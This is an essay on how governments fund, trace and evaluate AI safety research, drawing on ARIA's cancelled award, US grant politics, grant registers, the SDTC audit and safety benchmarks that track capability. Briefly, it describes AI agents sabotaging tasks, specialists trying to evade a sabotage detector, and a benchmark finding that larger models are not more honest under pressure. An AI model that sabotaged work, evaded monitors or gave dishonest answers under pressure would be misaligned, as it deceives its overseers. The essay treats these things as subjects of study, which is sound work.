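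ARIA planned to spend £18 million, about 30% of the budget, on a single award for machine learning. Its first *Safeguarded AI* call for this work, in April 2025, offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams. Each would have one or two full-time staff and three and a half months to write a full proposal. ARIA warned that it might then fund none of them. It also warned of "substantial misuse risks" if the research succeeded, and wanted the winner to review every release of papers, models and licences.

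Anyone could submit a full proposal to ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025) by 1 October, but only a British nonprofit could hold the award. A company or university would therefore have had to set up a separate nonprofit with its own board. Applicants had up to ten pages for their technical answers and up to forty for questions about the organisation, such as who would choose the board and how the nonprofit would avoid turning into a business. They also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, though these promises could be conditional on winning the grant. This requirement reduced reliance on ARIA, but it favoured teams that already knew rich donors.

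ARIA never made the award. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities ARIA planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. With the deadline close, he told colleagues ARIA would probably choose nobody. The chief technology officer suggested stopping the process immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

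Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. According to her *Safeguarded AI*, the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The work on applications also changed, according to ARIA's main *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA dropped a planned second round for areas such as energy and moved the focus to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects run to their scheduled end.

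ARIA now pays teams to build security-critical software with proofs that a computer can check. Its current *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes eight-week cycles in which a separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

The new plan also risks capability spillover. The mathematical tools are open source by default, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them "to advance formal reasoning capabilities", meaning the ability to write such proofs. He argues that better models would make the tools more useful. He may be right, but ARIA had planned to control releases strictly under the cancelled award, and it now intends to give the tools to everyone. A published assessment of the spillover would let outsiders judge that choice.

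### Was stopping the award a failure?

Criticism of ARIA's change of plan has some grounds. ARIA published its original plan in early 2024 and abandoned a central part of it less than two years later. Several teams had spent months designing an organisation that was never created. The programme also gave up much of its original ambition to change how the world deploys its most powerful AI.

Stopping was still the right decision as a use of public money. ARIA had offered at most £1 million for this part, out of a planned £19 million, because it paid for proposals before choosing a winner. Dalrymple's reason was, in effect, that the additionality had fallen, which made it harder for the remaining £18 million to break even.

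Stopping later would have cost far more. If ARIA had paid the £18 million evenly over two years, it would have spent £750,000 a month, or £6.75 million by the end of the ninth month. ARIA can end a grant with 60 days' notice under its standard terms, but it must then pay the recipient's unavoidable costs. A new laboratory's staff would also have lost their jobs, and officials might have kept paying to avoid that.

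The way ARIA reached the decision was less good. It had asked applicants to measure what existing tools could do, and to predict their own progress while allowing for general improvements in AI. But its calls set no level of general progress at which it would cancel the award. Instead, a few managers decided in conversation shortly before the deadline. ARIA also kept the £18 million within the programme, whose director has an obvious reason to keep it. Returning the money to ARIA's general budget and making the new plan compete with other uses would have been a harder test.

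### When politicians control the money

A funder with the power to stop research that has lost its value can also use it to punish researchers for unwelcome results. Both British agreements let the funder end a grant without giving a reason, on 60 days' notice at ARIA and 30 working days' notice at DSIT, and the US government has recently gone further.

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, the standards agency that had planned to fund RAND, had sent its outside AI safety partners a new cooperative research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". An agency can share staff and equipment with its partners under this type of agreement but cannot pay them, so the partners risked losing access to those resources rather than income. The change matched a January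 2025 executive order in which President Trump called for AI systems free from ideological bias. One unnamed researcher feared that models discriminating against some users would go unchecked. In June 2025 the government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A new government is entitled to change what its agencies study. But NIST's wording could discourage partners from reporting a real fault, such as a model that gives worse medical advice to women, if they think officials will call the finding ideological.

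Trump's order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (August 2025) affects grants across the government. He gives its aim as "ending offensive waste of tax dollars" and argues that all federal spending should improve American lives or advance American interests. Inside Government Contracts' *White House Issues Executive Order Focused on Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025) explains that agencies must check their discretionary grants, whose recipients they choose, against their own priorities. They must also add a right of termination for convenience, which lets the government end a grant even if the recipient has done nothing wrong.

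A Trump administration executive order requires grant agreements to include a clause letting the agency end a grant, including when the grant "no longer advances agency priorities", according to Potomac Law's *Executive Order Initiates Changes to Federal Grantmaking*. The National Law Review's *Navigating Grantmaking Maze New Federal Oversight Framework* notes that agencies have to add the clause to existing grants as well as new ones. Recipients will also need permission each time they draw money for general use, and must explain each request in writing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order Requires Enhanced Oversight*.

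In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rewriting the rules for federal grants to give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. In *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026), scientists say the proposal's limits on international work could exclude Americans from important discoveries. Such limits could also make it harder for American researchers to join projects like the Alignment Project. *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the rule would violate constitutional rights and the law on how agencies make rules. Others object too, and Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to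 federal grant rules* (2026) reports that opponents have threatened to sue.

The administration has a fair point that voters should be able to change what their taxes pay for. The critics' best evidence is what has already happened in education. *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Education Department ended more than $2 billion of grants in progress in 2025, often despite courts' objections. Some of that money was for school counsellors. ARIA, by contrast, cancelled an award before anyone had won it and let its existing projects finish.

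A temporary spending law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 stops the budget office from completing the new rule until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The administration can then go back to work on the rule unless Congress extends the pause. The law does not repeal the 2025 order, so agencies can presumably still add termination clauses to their own grants.

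An agreement can give some protection against political interference without forcing a government to fund useless work. It can list the permitted reasons for ending the funding, require the funder to publish its reason, and guarantee the laboratory's right to publish what it has already found. It can also require a new government that leaves for any other reason to pay six months of running costs, which is expensive but gives the researchers time to find another funder. A government with enough votes can still override these terms by changing the law.

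### A sample schedule for £10 million

In this invented example, a nonprofit gets £10 million over three years to build a program that detects sabotage by AI agents. Each payment until month 30 covers the next six months, so the nonprofit does not need large reserves and the ministry never risks much more than one instalment. The ministry holds back the last £0.5 million until the work is complete.

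| Month | Milestone before payment | Payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry approves the budget, security plan and named team. | £1.5m | £1.5m |
| 6 | The nonprofit delivers 400 sabotaged and 400 honest test runs, and measures how well the best existing program does on them. | £1.6m | £3.1m |
| 12 | The new program catches 70% of the sabotage, with false alarms on at most 2% of honest runs. | £1.8m | £4.9m |
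| 18 | An outside team repeats the result on AI models released since the grant began. | £1.8m | £6.7m |
| 24 | The program catches 85%, and a developer or public body has agreed to try it. | £1.6m | £8.3m |
| 30 | Specialists spend eight weeks trying to evade the program, and the nonprofit reports every success they had. | £1.2m | £9.5m |
| 36 | An auditor certifies the accounts, and the nonprofit publishes everything that the security and spillover reviewers have cleared. | £0.5m | £10.0m |

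With 400 sabotaged runs, a measured score of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 50 runs, the margin would be about 13 points, so the nonprofit could pass or fail by luck. The outside team keeps half of the runs secret.

The stop rule has four parts:

- If the nonprofit misses a milestone, the ministry pays only its running costs, up to £100,000 a month, for three months while it tries again.
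- If it misses the milestone a second time, the ministry ends the award with 60 days' notice and pays unavoidable costs of up to £400,000.
- At months 12 and 24, the outside team also tests the best program that anyone can get without the grant. If that program scores within five points of the nonprofit's, the ministry ends the award on the same terms, unless both sides agree on a harder goal that nobody else is likely to reach.
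- The ministry may not stop payment because it dislikes a finding. It must publish its reasons, and the nonprofit can appeal to an arbitrator whom both sides chose at the start.

If the nonprofit misses the month-12 milestone twice, the ministry will have paid it £3.1 million in instalments, plus up to £0.3 million for the extra three months and up to £0.4 million in closing costs. The total would be at most £3.8 million, leaving the ministry at least £6.2 million to spend elsewhere.

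## Finding out where the money went

The ministry in that example would get evidence before nearly every payment. A journalist checking on the same nonprofit would have only a line in a public register, any documents the ministry agrees to release, and whatever the nonprofit chooses to publish. State auditors can usually demand the nonprofit's records, but they are not required to examine any particular grant.

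### The rules in five jurisdictions

The table covers national or EU money only. An independent audit here means a check by an outside accountant whom the recipient hires.

| | Grant register and threshold | Who must answer information requests | State auditor's power over a private recipient | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal register, over C$25,000 | The federal funder | May inquire into recipients of C$1 million or more over five financial years | Federally incorporated nonprofits that live partly on grants or donations and have revenue above C$250,000 |
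| Germany | Funding Catalogue (Förderkatalog), incomplete, no general threshold | The federal funder | May audit any recipient of a federal grant | No general duty, but the recipient must show the funder how it used the money |
| UK | Government grants register, no stated minimum | The public funder, except ARIA | May see documents about the grant, for financial audit | Larger charities and companies, under general law |
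| US | USAspending.gov, from $25,000 | The federal funder | May see records about the award | Nonprofits and universities that spend $1 million or more of federal awards in a year |
| EU | Financial Transparency System, no general minimum for grants | The EU institution | May inspect records on the recipient's premises | In Horizon Europe, the main research programme, a certificate once the EU's share of costs reaches €430,000 |

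Canada publishes its grants much sooner than Britain does. Under the Government of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985), a department that signs a grant or contribution agreement on 1 April has to publish it by 30 July. The British register comes out once a year, about 12 months after the end of the financial year it covers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and methodology information for government grants data and statistics* (2025). A grant from April 2025 should appear in about March 2027. ARIA opened and abandoned its £18 million competition in about six months, so a reader who relies on an annual register can easily miss a change of plan.

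Germany has no complete equivalent. Several ministries list their research projects in the Funding Catalogue, with the recipient, the sum and the dates, but others do not use it. A laboratory that isn't in the catalogue may still have received federal money.

In all five places, a member of the public sends an information request to the public funder, because the private recipient has no duty to answer. Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985), for example, gives access to information "under the control of the Government of Canada". A requester normally cannot get a laboratory's internal emails, but can get its progress reports to the ministry unless an exemption applies. The reporting clauses in the agreement therefore limit what outsiders can obtain. Lantern Lab's ministry, which asked for no reports, would have had almost nothing to release.

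The US makes one narrow exception. If a university or nonprofit publishes findings from a federal grant, and an agency then relies on them for a rule with the force of law, the public can ask the agency to obtain the underlying data. The exception could cover a safety test that became the basis of a federal regulation, but it would not cover an ordinary research paper.

### What a state auditor can inspect

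The Government of Canada's *Auditor General Act* (2006) allows the Auditor General to inquire into whether a funding recipient kept to its agreement, kept proper accounts and used the money with due regard to economy and efficiency. She may not judge whether the work was effective, only whether the recipient has satisfactory procedures for measuring and reporting effectiveness, so a laboratory whose research failed could still meet the standard.

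The Government of Canada's *Financial Administration Act* (1985) limits this power to recipients of at least C$1 million over five financial years, and excludes contracts for goods and services. It also counts only money that comes from the government or its legal agents. CIFAR is an independent charity, so the power probably does not cover the researchers CIFAR pays, although it clearly covers CIFAR itself.

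In Britain, HM Treasury's order *Rights of Access of Comptroller and Auditor General* (2003) lets the head of the National Audit Office see documents about a grant that the recipient holds, however small the grant. Anyone holding them must also explain them on request. The order covers contractors and their subcontractors, but it seems not to cover suppliers under a grant. If a laboratory spends £30,000 of its grant on rented computers, the auditor can read the laboratory's copy of the invoice but has no clear right to see the computer company's records. The order is for financial audit, so an auditor who wants to know whether the laboratory spent the money well will usually need a right of access in the grant agreement.

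Germany's Federal Court of Audit can go further, because section 91 of the Federal Budget Code allows it to examine the rest of a grant recipient's finances if it considers this necessary. This is useful when a laboratory has several funders, because an auditor who sees only the papers for one grant cannot tell whether a donor has already paid the same salary. The EU treaties give the European Court of Auditors access to the premises of anyone who receives EU money. In the US, federal grant rules give the Comptroller General and agencies' inspectors general access to the records of recipients and of the organisations recipients pass money to.

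### One entry in the Canadian register

National Research Council Canada's *AI Assist* is a typical entry in the federal register. It records a small award to a legal research company, but an award to an AI safety organisation would have the same fields.

| Field | What the entry shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Hadamard AI of St. John's, legally 15226023 Canada Inc. | Owners, staff and suppliers |
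| Title and description | A pilot to evaluate AI models that reason in steps, and to set "quantitative technical objectives" | The objectives |
| Expected results | The purpose of the whole funding programme | Any result expected from this project |
| Agreement type | Contribution | The agreement and its conditions |
| Amount | C$40,000 | Payments so far, and money from other funders |
| Dates | 28 April to 27 October 2025 | Milestones, and whether the company finished the work |

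The entry includes the number of the recipient's electoral district and a field for expected results. An official has filled the results field, which looks the most useful for judging the spending, by copying the programme's purpose word for word. The copied text states that the programme supports "innovative or technology-driven" products but doesn't explain how to tell whether this pilot succeeded.

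A searcher can use the business number field to find other awards to the same company, even under another name. The reference number includes the financial year and quarter, which helps match an award to a minister's announcement. If the department later changes an award's value, it has to publish the new one.

A different document, the Public Accounts, shows what the government actually paid. The accounts name each recipient of C$100,000 or more and give the total paid, as the Government of Canada's *Volume III, Section 6* (2022) explains. They might list C$400,000 for the first year of a laboratory's C$3 million agreement, which could mean that the laboratory is hiring slowly or has missed a milestone. The C$40,000 pilot is too small to be named there.

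Small awards can also stay out of the register. A department that signs two agreements with one laboratory, each worth C$24,000, need not publish either, even though it has promised C$48,000 in total.

### Following an Alignment Project grant

The first steps in tracing one of the Alignment Project's 60 grants are easy. The AI Security Institute advertised the fund on the government's grant-finding site, where it named the funders, gave the usual size of a grant and promised computing time from Amazon Web Services. It also warned companies that the funders would set additional terms for them, but did not list those terms there. The list of winners followed in February 2026.

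The winners' announcement gives a total for the whole fund, so anyone looking for one laboratory's share needs the government grants register. The latest edition, published with the UK government's *Grants Statistics Bulletin 2024 to 2025* (2026), covers the year to 31 March 2025, which ended four months before the fund opened. The UK government's *Government grants statistics 2025 to 2026* announces the next edition, which should appear in about March 2027 if officials keep to their usual timetable. Any grant the institute signed after 31 March 2026 belongs in the edition after that, so a two-year project could be almost over by the time its entry appears.

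Entries also need careful reading. Some ministries record the amount they budgeted, and others the amount they paid. The register covers only UK government grants, so it may leave out any part of a project that OpenAI or another private funder paid for. The address may be the recipient's head office rather than where the researchers work.

Some payments can come to light sooner, because ministries publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000. The housing ministry's list, MHCLG (2025), records £37,450 paid to Arculus Cyber Security for consultancy on 1 September 2025, and was online by late November. A £1 million DSIT grant paid in equal monthly amounts over two years should appear on that ministry's list, since each payment is about £42,000. But if a £100,000 grant is paid monthly over a year, the payments are about £8,300 each and none will be listed.

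Public registers trace the grant to the laboratory, but they don't show how much of it went on salaries, which company rented out the computers, or whether an experiment failed. The laboratory's annual accounts may help, but they often combine several grants in one figure. Anyone can ask DSIT for the milestone reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but DSIT can withhold parts whose release would harm national security or somebody's commercial interests. If DSIT releases the reports, they are probably the best evidence an outsider can get.

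### Money that the registers miss

An announced sum enters Canada's register only after someone signs an agreement, which may be for less. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) may never appear there. In *The feds are picking Canadian tech winners through MOUs*, Riehl reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants more MOUs like Cohere's to speed up procurement. Eliot Pence, the founder of a defence company, told Riehl that a government can use them to avoid the usual months of competition. Officials may therefore have chosen a company long before a contract above C$10,000 appears in the public record.

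Intermediaries create a larger gap. Canada's register leaves out money that a recipient passes on to third parties, according to the Government of Canada, and the British register includes only the first organisation to receive a grant. A search for one of CIFAR's researchers in the Canadian register may therefore find nothing, even if public money pays for the whole project. This does little harm, because CIFAR announces its projects. The gap matters more for DSIT's £2.3 million contract with Smarter Society, because the public notice does not name the people who supplied the tests. The American rules are better. A recipient that passes on $30,000 or more of a federal grant has to report who received it, though an organisation that receives money this way does not have to report passing it on again.

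Computing time is hard to trace because grant registers record money. Amazon's contribution to the Alignment Project is a private gift, so it will not appear as a government grant. Time on a public supercomputer is public support, but the register would probably list the organisation that built the machine, not the laboratories that use it. A funder could fix this by publishing each laboratory's hours, the type of chip and the cost to the public.

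Companies can also object to disclosure. *FOIA Exemption 4* (Turner and Castellano, 2017) describes how American contractors use exemptions to protect their own information while requesting their competitors'. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier to withhold such information by ruling that a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. A German authority may release trade secrets only if the company consents. These protections are reasonable for a method that a company sells, but much less convincing for the price the public paid or the date a test was due.

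National security is a better reason for secrecy, particularly for tests about weapons. British officials remove some grants from the register on security or commercial grounds. But they calculate the published totals from the complete data, so anyone can add up the visible entries and compare the sum with the total. Part of the difference will be ordinary accounting adjustments, but a large difference suggests how much grant money a ministry has left out of the register, though not who received it.

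Funders can usually keep tests secret without hiding who makes them. The European Commission keeps its tests for chemical and biological risks private, but it is public knowledge that FAR.AI leads the group that builds them. A British funder could usually publish the recipient, the sum and the general purpose of the funding. Where even the recipient's name is too sensitive to publish, the state auditor should see the file.

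### ARIA's exemption from freedom of information

Requests for the progress reports of a Safeguarded AI project would fail because ARIA, which funds the programme, is not on the list of public bodies covered by the UK's Freedom of Information Act. Parliament left it off when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers wanted a small agency that could move quickly, and they argued that answering requests would take up its staff's time.

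Campaigners replied mainly that the Freedom of Information Act already protects commercial secrets and research interests, as the Campaign for Freedom of Information said in a statement included in Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law* (2021). Unlock Democracy added in *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* that DARPA, the American agency on which ministers modelled ARIA, has to answer requests even though it works on national security. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, also wanted it to cover ARIA, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. The ICO records that the House of Lords rejected an amendment on the subject by 134 votes to 126.

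In May 2021 somebody asked the business ministry for the government's evidence for the exemption. The ministry refused, saying officials were still developing the policy. The ICO's *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022) ordered it to release the information within 35 days, but by then the bill had been law for two months. *Revealed* (2022), by openDemocracy, the news site that won the case, quotes experts who thought the papers confirmed "how weak the government's case is".

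The argument about staff time looks weak. If ARIA received 100 requests a year and each took ten hours, answering them would take 1,000 hours, less than one full-time job, at an agency that started with a budget of £800 million. A better argument would be that researchers take fewer risks if they expect newspapers to report their failures. But the funders of the Alignment Project back risky research too, and DSIT, which runs it, has to answer requests.

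The exemption does not cover environmental information, which falls under separate rules that still apply to ARIA. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) describes how two journalists, Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin, used these rules. In August 2024 they asked about an ARIA programme that measures the climate. ARIA replied that this was not environmental information, and repeated the claim in October after a review that its chief executive was to lead. In February 2025, after the ICO disagreed, ARIA released a detailed list of what it had funded. Someone asking about AI safety could use these rules only for a project linked to the environment, such as one on power stations.

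ARIA publishes lists of the projects it funds, and the public can ask DSIT for any papers that DSIT holds about ARIA. The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts, so the 2003 order also gives the Office access to recipients' documents. But in the latest grants bulletin, DSIT lists the public bodies whose grants it reported, and ARIA isn't among them. Someone who starts with the register may not realise that Safeguarded AI is missing.

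### Sustainable Development Technology Canada

One of Canada's worst recent failures in research funding happened at Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), even though it had a contribution agreement, a board of directors and a senior official at its meetings. The government set up SDTC as a nonprofit foundation in 2001 to fund companies with new environmental technology. It signed nine agreements with SDTC, worth C$2.1 billion in all, and SDTC chose the companies.

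Some of SDTC's former employees, rather than the public registers, exposed the problem. Their allegations of financial mismanagement reached the board in January 2023 and the industry department in February. The board hired the law firm of SDTC's own outside lawyer to investigate. The department hired a consultant, whose report in September identified inconsistencies in SDTC's governance, its handling of conflicts of interest and its compliance with the agreements. In November the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, decided to carry out an audit.

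The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 6—Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) covers March 2017 to December 2023, a period in which SDTC's board approved C$856 million for 420 projects. The auditors examined 58 of them and found ten that were ineligible or whose files did not show eligibility. Some did not involve a new technology, for example. The board had approved C$59 million for these ten, and SDTC had paid out C$51 million of it.

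Of the 58 projects in the sample, 16 were included because they were named in the allegations, and six of those were ineligible. The auditors chose the other 42 to represent the rest, and four of those were ineligible, about a quarter of the rate among the named projects. The combined rate of 10 in 58, or about 17%, is therefore higher than the usual rate. Using the representative sample, the auditors estimated that about one in ten of the remaining 168 projects, or roughly 16 more, were also ineligible.

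The auditors also found 90 cases in which SDTC broke its own rules on conflicts of interest. These cases were connected to decisions worth nearly C$76 million.

| Kind of funding | Cases | Funding approved |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 relief payments | 63 | C$11.9 million |
| Very early companies (Seed) | 12 | C$1.2 million |
| Start-ups | 10 | C$24.8 million |
| Growing companies (Scale-up) | 4 | C$33.0 million |
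| Networks and partners (Ecosystem) | 1 | C$5.0 million |

Most of the cases come from two votes on Covid-19 relief for SDTC's whole portfolio. The directors said lawyers had told them they did not need to withdraw. SDTC argued that better records would have removed at least 41 of the 90 cases, which would leave at most 49. The serious ones are probably among the 25 in which, according to the minutes, directors declared an interest and then voted on funding for particular recipients.

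Neither total measures stolen or wasted money. The C$59 million and the C$76 million overlap by C$12 million, because two of the ineligible projects also involved conflicts. The auditors found no reason to think that the other projects with conflicts were ineligible, and could not tell whether the votes would have gone differently if the directors had left the room. They did not examine what the projects achieved.

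The audit reflects badly on the industry department. The department checked SDTC's cash forecasts before each payment, but the forecasts could not show whether the money went to eligible projects. It never audited SDTC's compliance with the agreements during those years. An assistant deputy minister regularly attended board meetings, but nobody had written down what his role was. The directors took his presence to mean that the department approved of their decisions, while he saw his role differently.

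On the day the audit came out in June 2024, the government announced that it would move SDTC's work to the National Research Council. *Trouble-plagued Sustainable Development Technology Corporation is now officially history* (Lowey, 2026) reports that 167 funding agreements had moved by March 2025 and that SDTC has since dissolved. Its chief executive and its chair, Annette Verschuren, had resigned in late 2023, and both denied the allegations. In July 2024 the ethics commissioner found that Verschuren had broken federal conflict-of-interest rules. The police opened an investigation, which had produced no public result by February 2026. Companies with honest projects were also harmed by the failure, because new money for clean technology did not become available again until July 2025.

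### How far an AI safety nonprofit resembles SDTC

Like SDTC, a publicly funded AI safety nonprofit may work at arm's length from ministers, in a field so small that most qualified directors have ties to companies or other laboratories. SDTC's founding law required it to find directors who worked in environmental technology, and SDTC told the auditors that conflicts were therefore "inherent in the Act". The benefits of both kinds of work are also hard to check. In 12 of 18 completed SDTC projects that the auditors reviewed, the later estimate of the cut in greenhouse gases was on average half what SDTC had expected when it assessed the proposals. A fall in the risk of an AI disaster is much harder to estimate than a cut in emissions.

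SDTC gave grants to other organisations, so its directors could vote money to companies in which they had an interest. A laboratory that spends its grant on its own research gives its directors fewer such chances, though conflicts of interest can still arise when it buys computing time from a director's company or gives part of the work to a director's university. CIFAR and the Alignment Project resemble SDTC more closely than LawZero does, because their main job is to choose who gets money.

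SDTC had other weaknesses that a nonprofit can avoid by keeping its members' seats filled and applying the same rule on shareholdings to everybody. Its directors could hold shares in companies it funded, although its ordinary employees could not, and it had no register of directors' interests until 2022. The law required 15 members to represent the public and appoint some of the directors, but by 2020 only two were left. Those two appointed five directors without the quorum the bylaws required.

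A funder would learn more by comparing directors' outside interests with their votes and the nonprofit's large purchases than by appointing directors to the board. An official could make this comparison in a few days each year. The government appointed seven of SDTC's 15 directors, including the chair, but that was not enough. SDTC's department already had the board's minutes, including those that recorded the 25 votes.

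## Judging whether the money was well spent

Complete records show where public money went, but not whether it was worth spending. The auditors who examined SDTC could identify ineligible projects, but they did not look at what the projects achieved. Governments have general standards for judging their spending, and economists have measured the effects of research grants in other fields. An evaluator can apply these standards and methods to AI safety, although most programmes are too small for firm statistical conclusions.

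### The official standards

British officials use the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) to decide whether to spend public money, and a different guide to evaluate the spending afterwards. *The Green Book* defines value for money as a "balanced judgement about the optimal use of public resources" to meet a proposal's objectives. Officials weigh costs and benefits, including those they cannot express in pounds, along with the effect on the public finances, who gains and loses, and the risks. They may not reject a proposal solely because its benefits in pounds are too low relative to its costs. This rule helps AI safety proposals, because officials generally cannot put a price on national security.

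For benefits like these, officials can calculate a switching value, the value one figure would have to reach to reverse the decision. The break-even risk reduction in the earlier example is a switching value, though a British official would calculate it a little differently. The Green Book counts only benefits to UK residents and normally leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes. Officials also discount future benefits, so £1 billion of damage avoided in 20 years counts as about £500 million today. They use a lower rate for health and life, at which a life saved in 20 years counts for about three-quarters of a life saved now. Leaving out the cost of taxation makes a project easier to justify, while discounting and excluding benefits to non-residents make it harder.

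The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) describes three ways to look back at a programme. A process evaluation examines how officials and recipients ran it, an impact evaluation estimates what changed because of it, and a value-for-money evaluation compares its benefits with its costs. The same grant can do well on one and badly on another. Officials might choose a laboratory fairly and get a useful test that nobody else would have built, then learn that a contract would have produced it for half the price.

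State auditors usually apply the narrower tests of economy, efficiency and effectiveness. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Framework for Identifying Risk in Grant and Contribution Programs* requires the officials who manage grants to meet them too. The Magenta Book offers a version with a fourth test, equity, under which an evaluator might check whether a safety tool works as well in Welsh as in English. An auditor may be satisfied with a laboratory that bought its computing time cheaply and met every target in its agreement. Under the Green Book, appraisers should also have considered whether another laboratory, or a new regulation, could have met the objective at lower cost.

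Canadian law requires federal departments to review the relevance and effectiveness of each ongoing grant programme every five years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy on Results* (2023) exempts programmes that spend less than C$5 million a year on average, so a programme that spent C$20 million over five years would be exempt. For larger programmes, the Secretariat's *Directive on Results* (2016) also requires departments to assess efficiency and publish the evaluation.

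A programme can have a single recipient, so the duty to evaluate could apply to one very large award. But the duty covers only ongoing programmes, and a department could argue that a one-off award isn't ongoing. It could also treat the award as a small part of a bigger programme, and the evaluators might then give the laboratory only a few paragraphs. If the department promises a separate evaluation when it asks the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that approves spending) for the money, the directive makes that evaluation compulsory.

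Canada may soon relax these rules. *Treasury Board Policy on Results* (Faragone, January 2026) presented plans to require fewer grant evaluations and focus the rest on value for money. In April, the president of the Treasury Board received a briefing note on the subject from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Redesign of the Treasury Board Policy on Results* (2026). In August, the government's web page *Evaluation in the Government of Canada* still listed the 2016 rules.

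No government appears to have published an evaluation of an AI safety grant programme. It is too early to measure the Alignment Project's impact, since the institute announced the awards only in February 2026. But officials could already publish a process evaluation, including a check on whether the first stage lost good proposals. British ministries have to list their planned, current and finished evaluations in a public registry, so outsiders can at least find out whether one is planned. The 11 projects that the US National Science Foundation first funded in 2023 are old enough for an early look at results.

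### From money to less harm

An evaluator can start by writing down how the grant is supposed to reduce harm. Suppose a ministry pays £3 million for research on detecting sabotage by AI agents. The money pays for staff and computing time, the staff produce papers and software, a developer or regulator uses the software, and fewer agents get away with sabotage. The table gives a possible measure for each step.

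| Link | Usable measure | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending against the agreed budget | A laboratory can spend on schedule and achieve nothing. |
| Staff and computing | Months of work and hours of computing time on the project | The staff may have come from another safety project, which then stopped. |
| Papers and tools | Results that an outside team has repeated | A team can choose easy results that are sure to repeat. |
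| Use by developers or regulators | Decisions that somebody changed because of the tool | The developer may have planned the change already. |
| Less harm | Successful sabotage per million tasks, before and after | Better detection raises the number of known cases, even if the true number falls. |

Counting papers takes no expertise, but it rewards volume. A team can spread one good result over three papers, while a team that works for a year to show that a popular method fails may publish only one. Funders would do better to let each laboratory choose its two best pieces of work, and to pay outside experts to read them.

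The chain also helps an evaluator see where a project failed. If a laboratory built a good detector that no developer adopted, the next grant should perhaps pay for an engineer to install it at a company rather than for more research. FAR.AI's work on manipulation got further along the chain, because Google changed a model in response.

### Safety scores that track general capability

Developers and researchers often report progress as a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. But a model can score higher on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety.

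They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

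| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62% |
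| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

General ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. The amount of computing used in training predicted a model's TruthfulQA score about as well as capability did. A funder who paid for a higher score may therefore have bought little beyond what a bigger model would have provided anyway.

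Ren and colleagues describe the last two correlations in the table as low, but −67% is a strong negative correlation. A project that reduces sycophancy works against the general trend, so its gains are easier to credit to the research. A correlation near zero is weaker evidence in a project's favour, because a badly designed benchmark may measure nothing useful.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 26 models. Even if the models were all independent, the 62% for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anything from about 30% to 80%. The models, which include Llama 3 and Mixtral, are also far weaker than those of 2026, so the correlations may have changed.

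At least one later test supports the distinction. In 2025 several of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark that records how a model answers a question under neutral conditions and then pressures it to contradict that answer. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest.

The formula behind a score also matters. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a 96% correlation with accuracy. The other, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20% correlation. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model, but it is misleading when the models differ.

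A funder can deal with much of this problem by asking for a capability score alongside every safety score. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of capability comes with 0.8 extra points on a safety benchmark. A laboratory's new model gains 10 points of capability and 11 of safety. The trend accounts for eight of those 11 points, and the other three may be due to the safety research.

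### What would have happened anyway

Comparing results before and after a grant can mislead, because the rest of the field improves over the same period. If a grant-funded sabotage detector goes from catching 40% of cases to 75%, while free software goes from 40% to 65%, the grant explains at most ten points of the gain. To judge a whole programme, an evaluator needs to compare the funded projects with similar ones that did not get the money.

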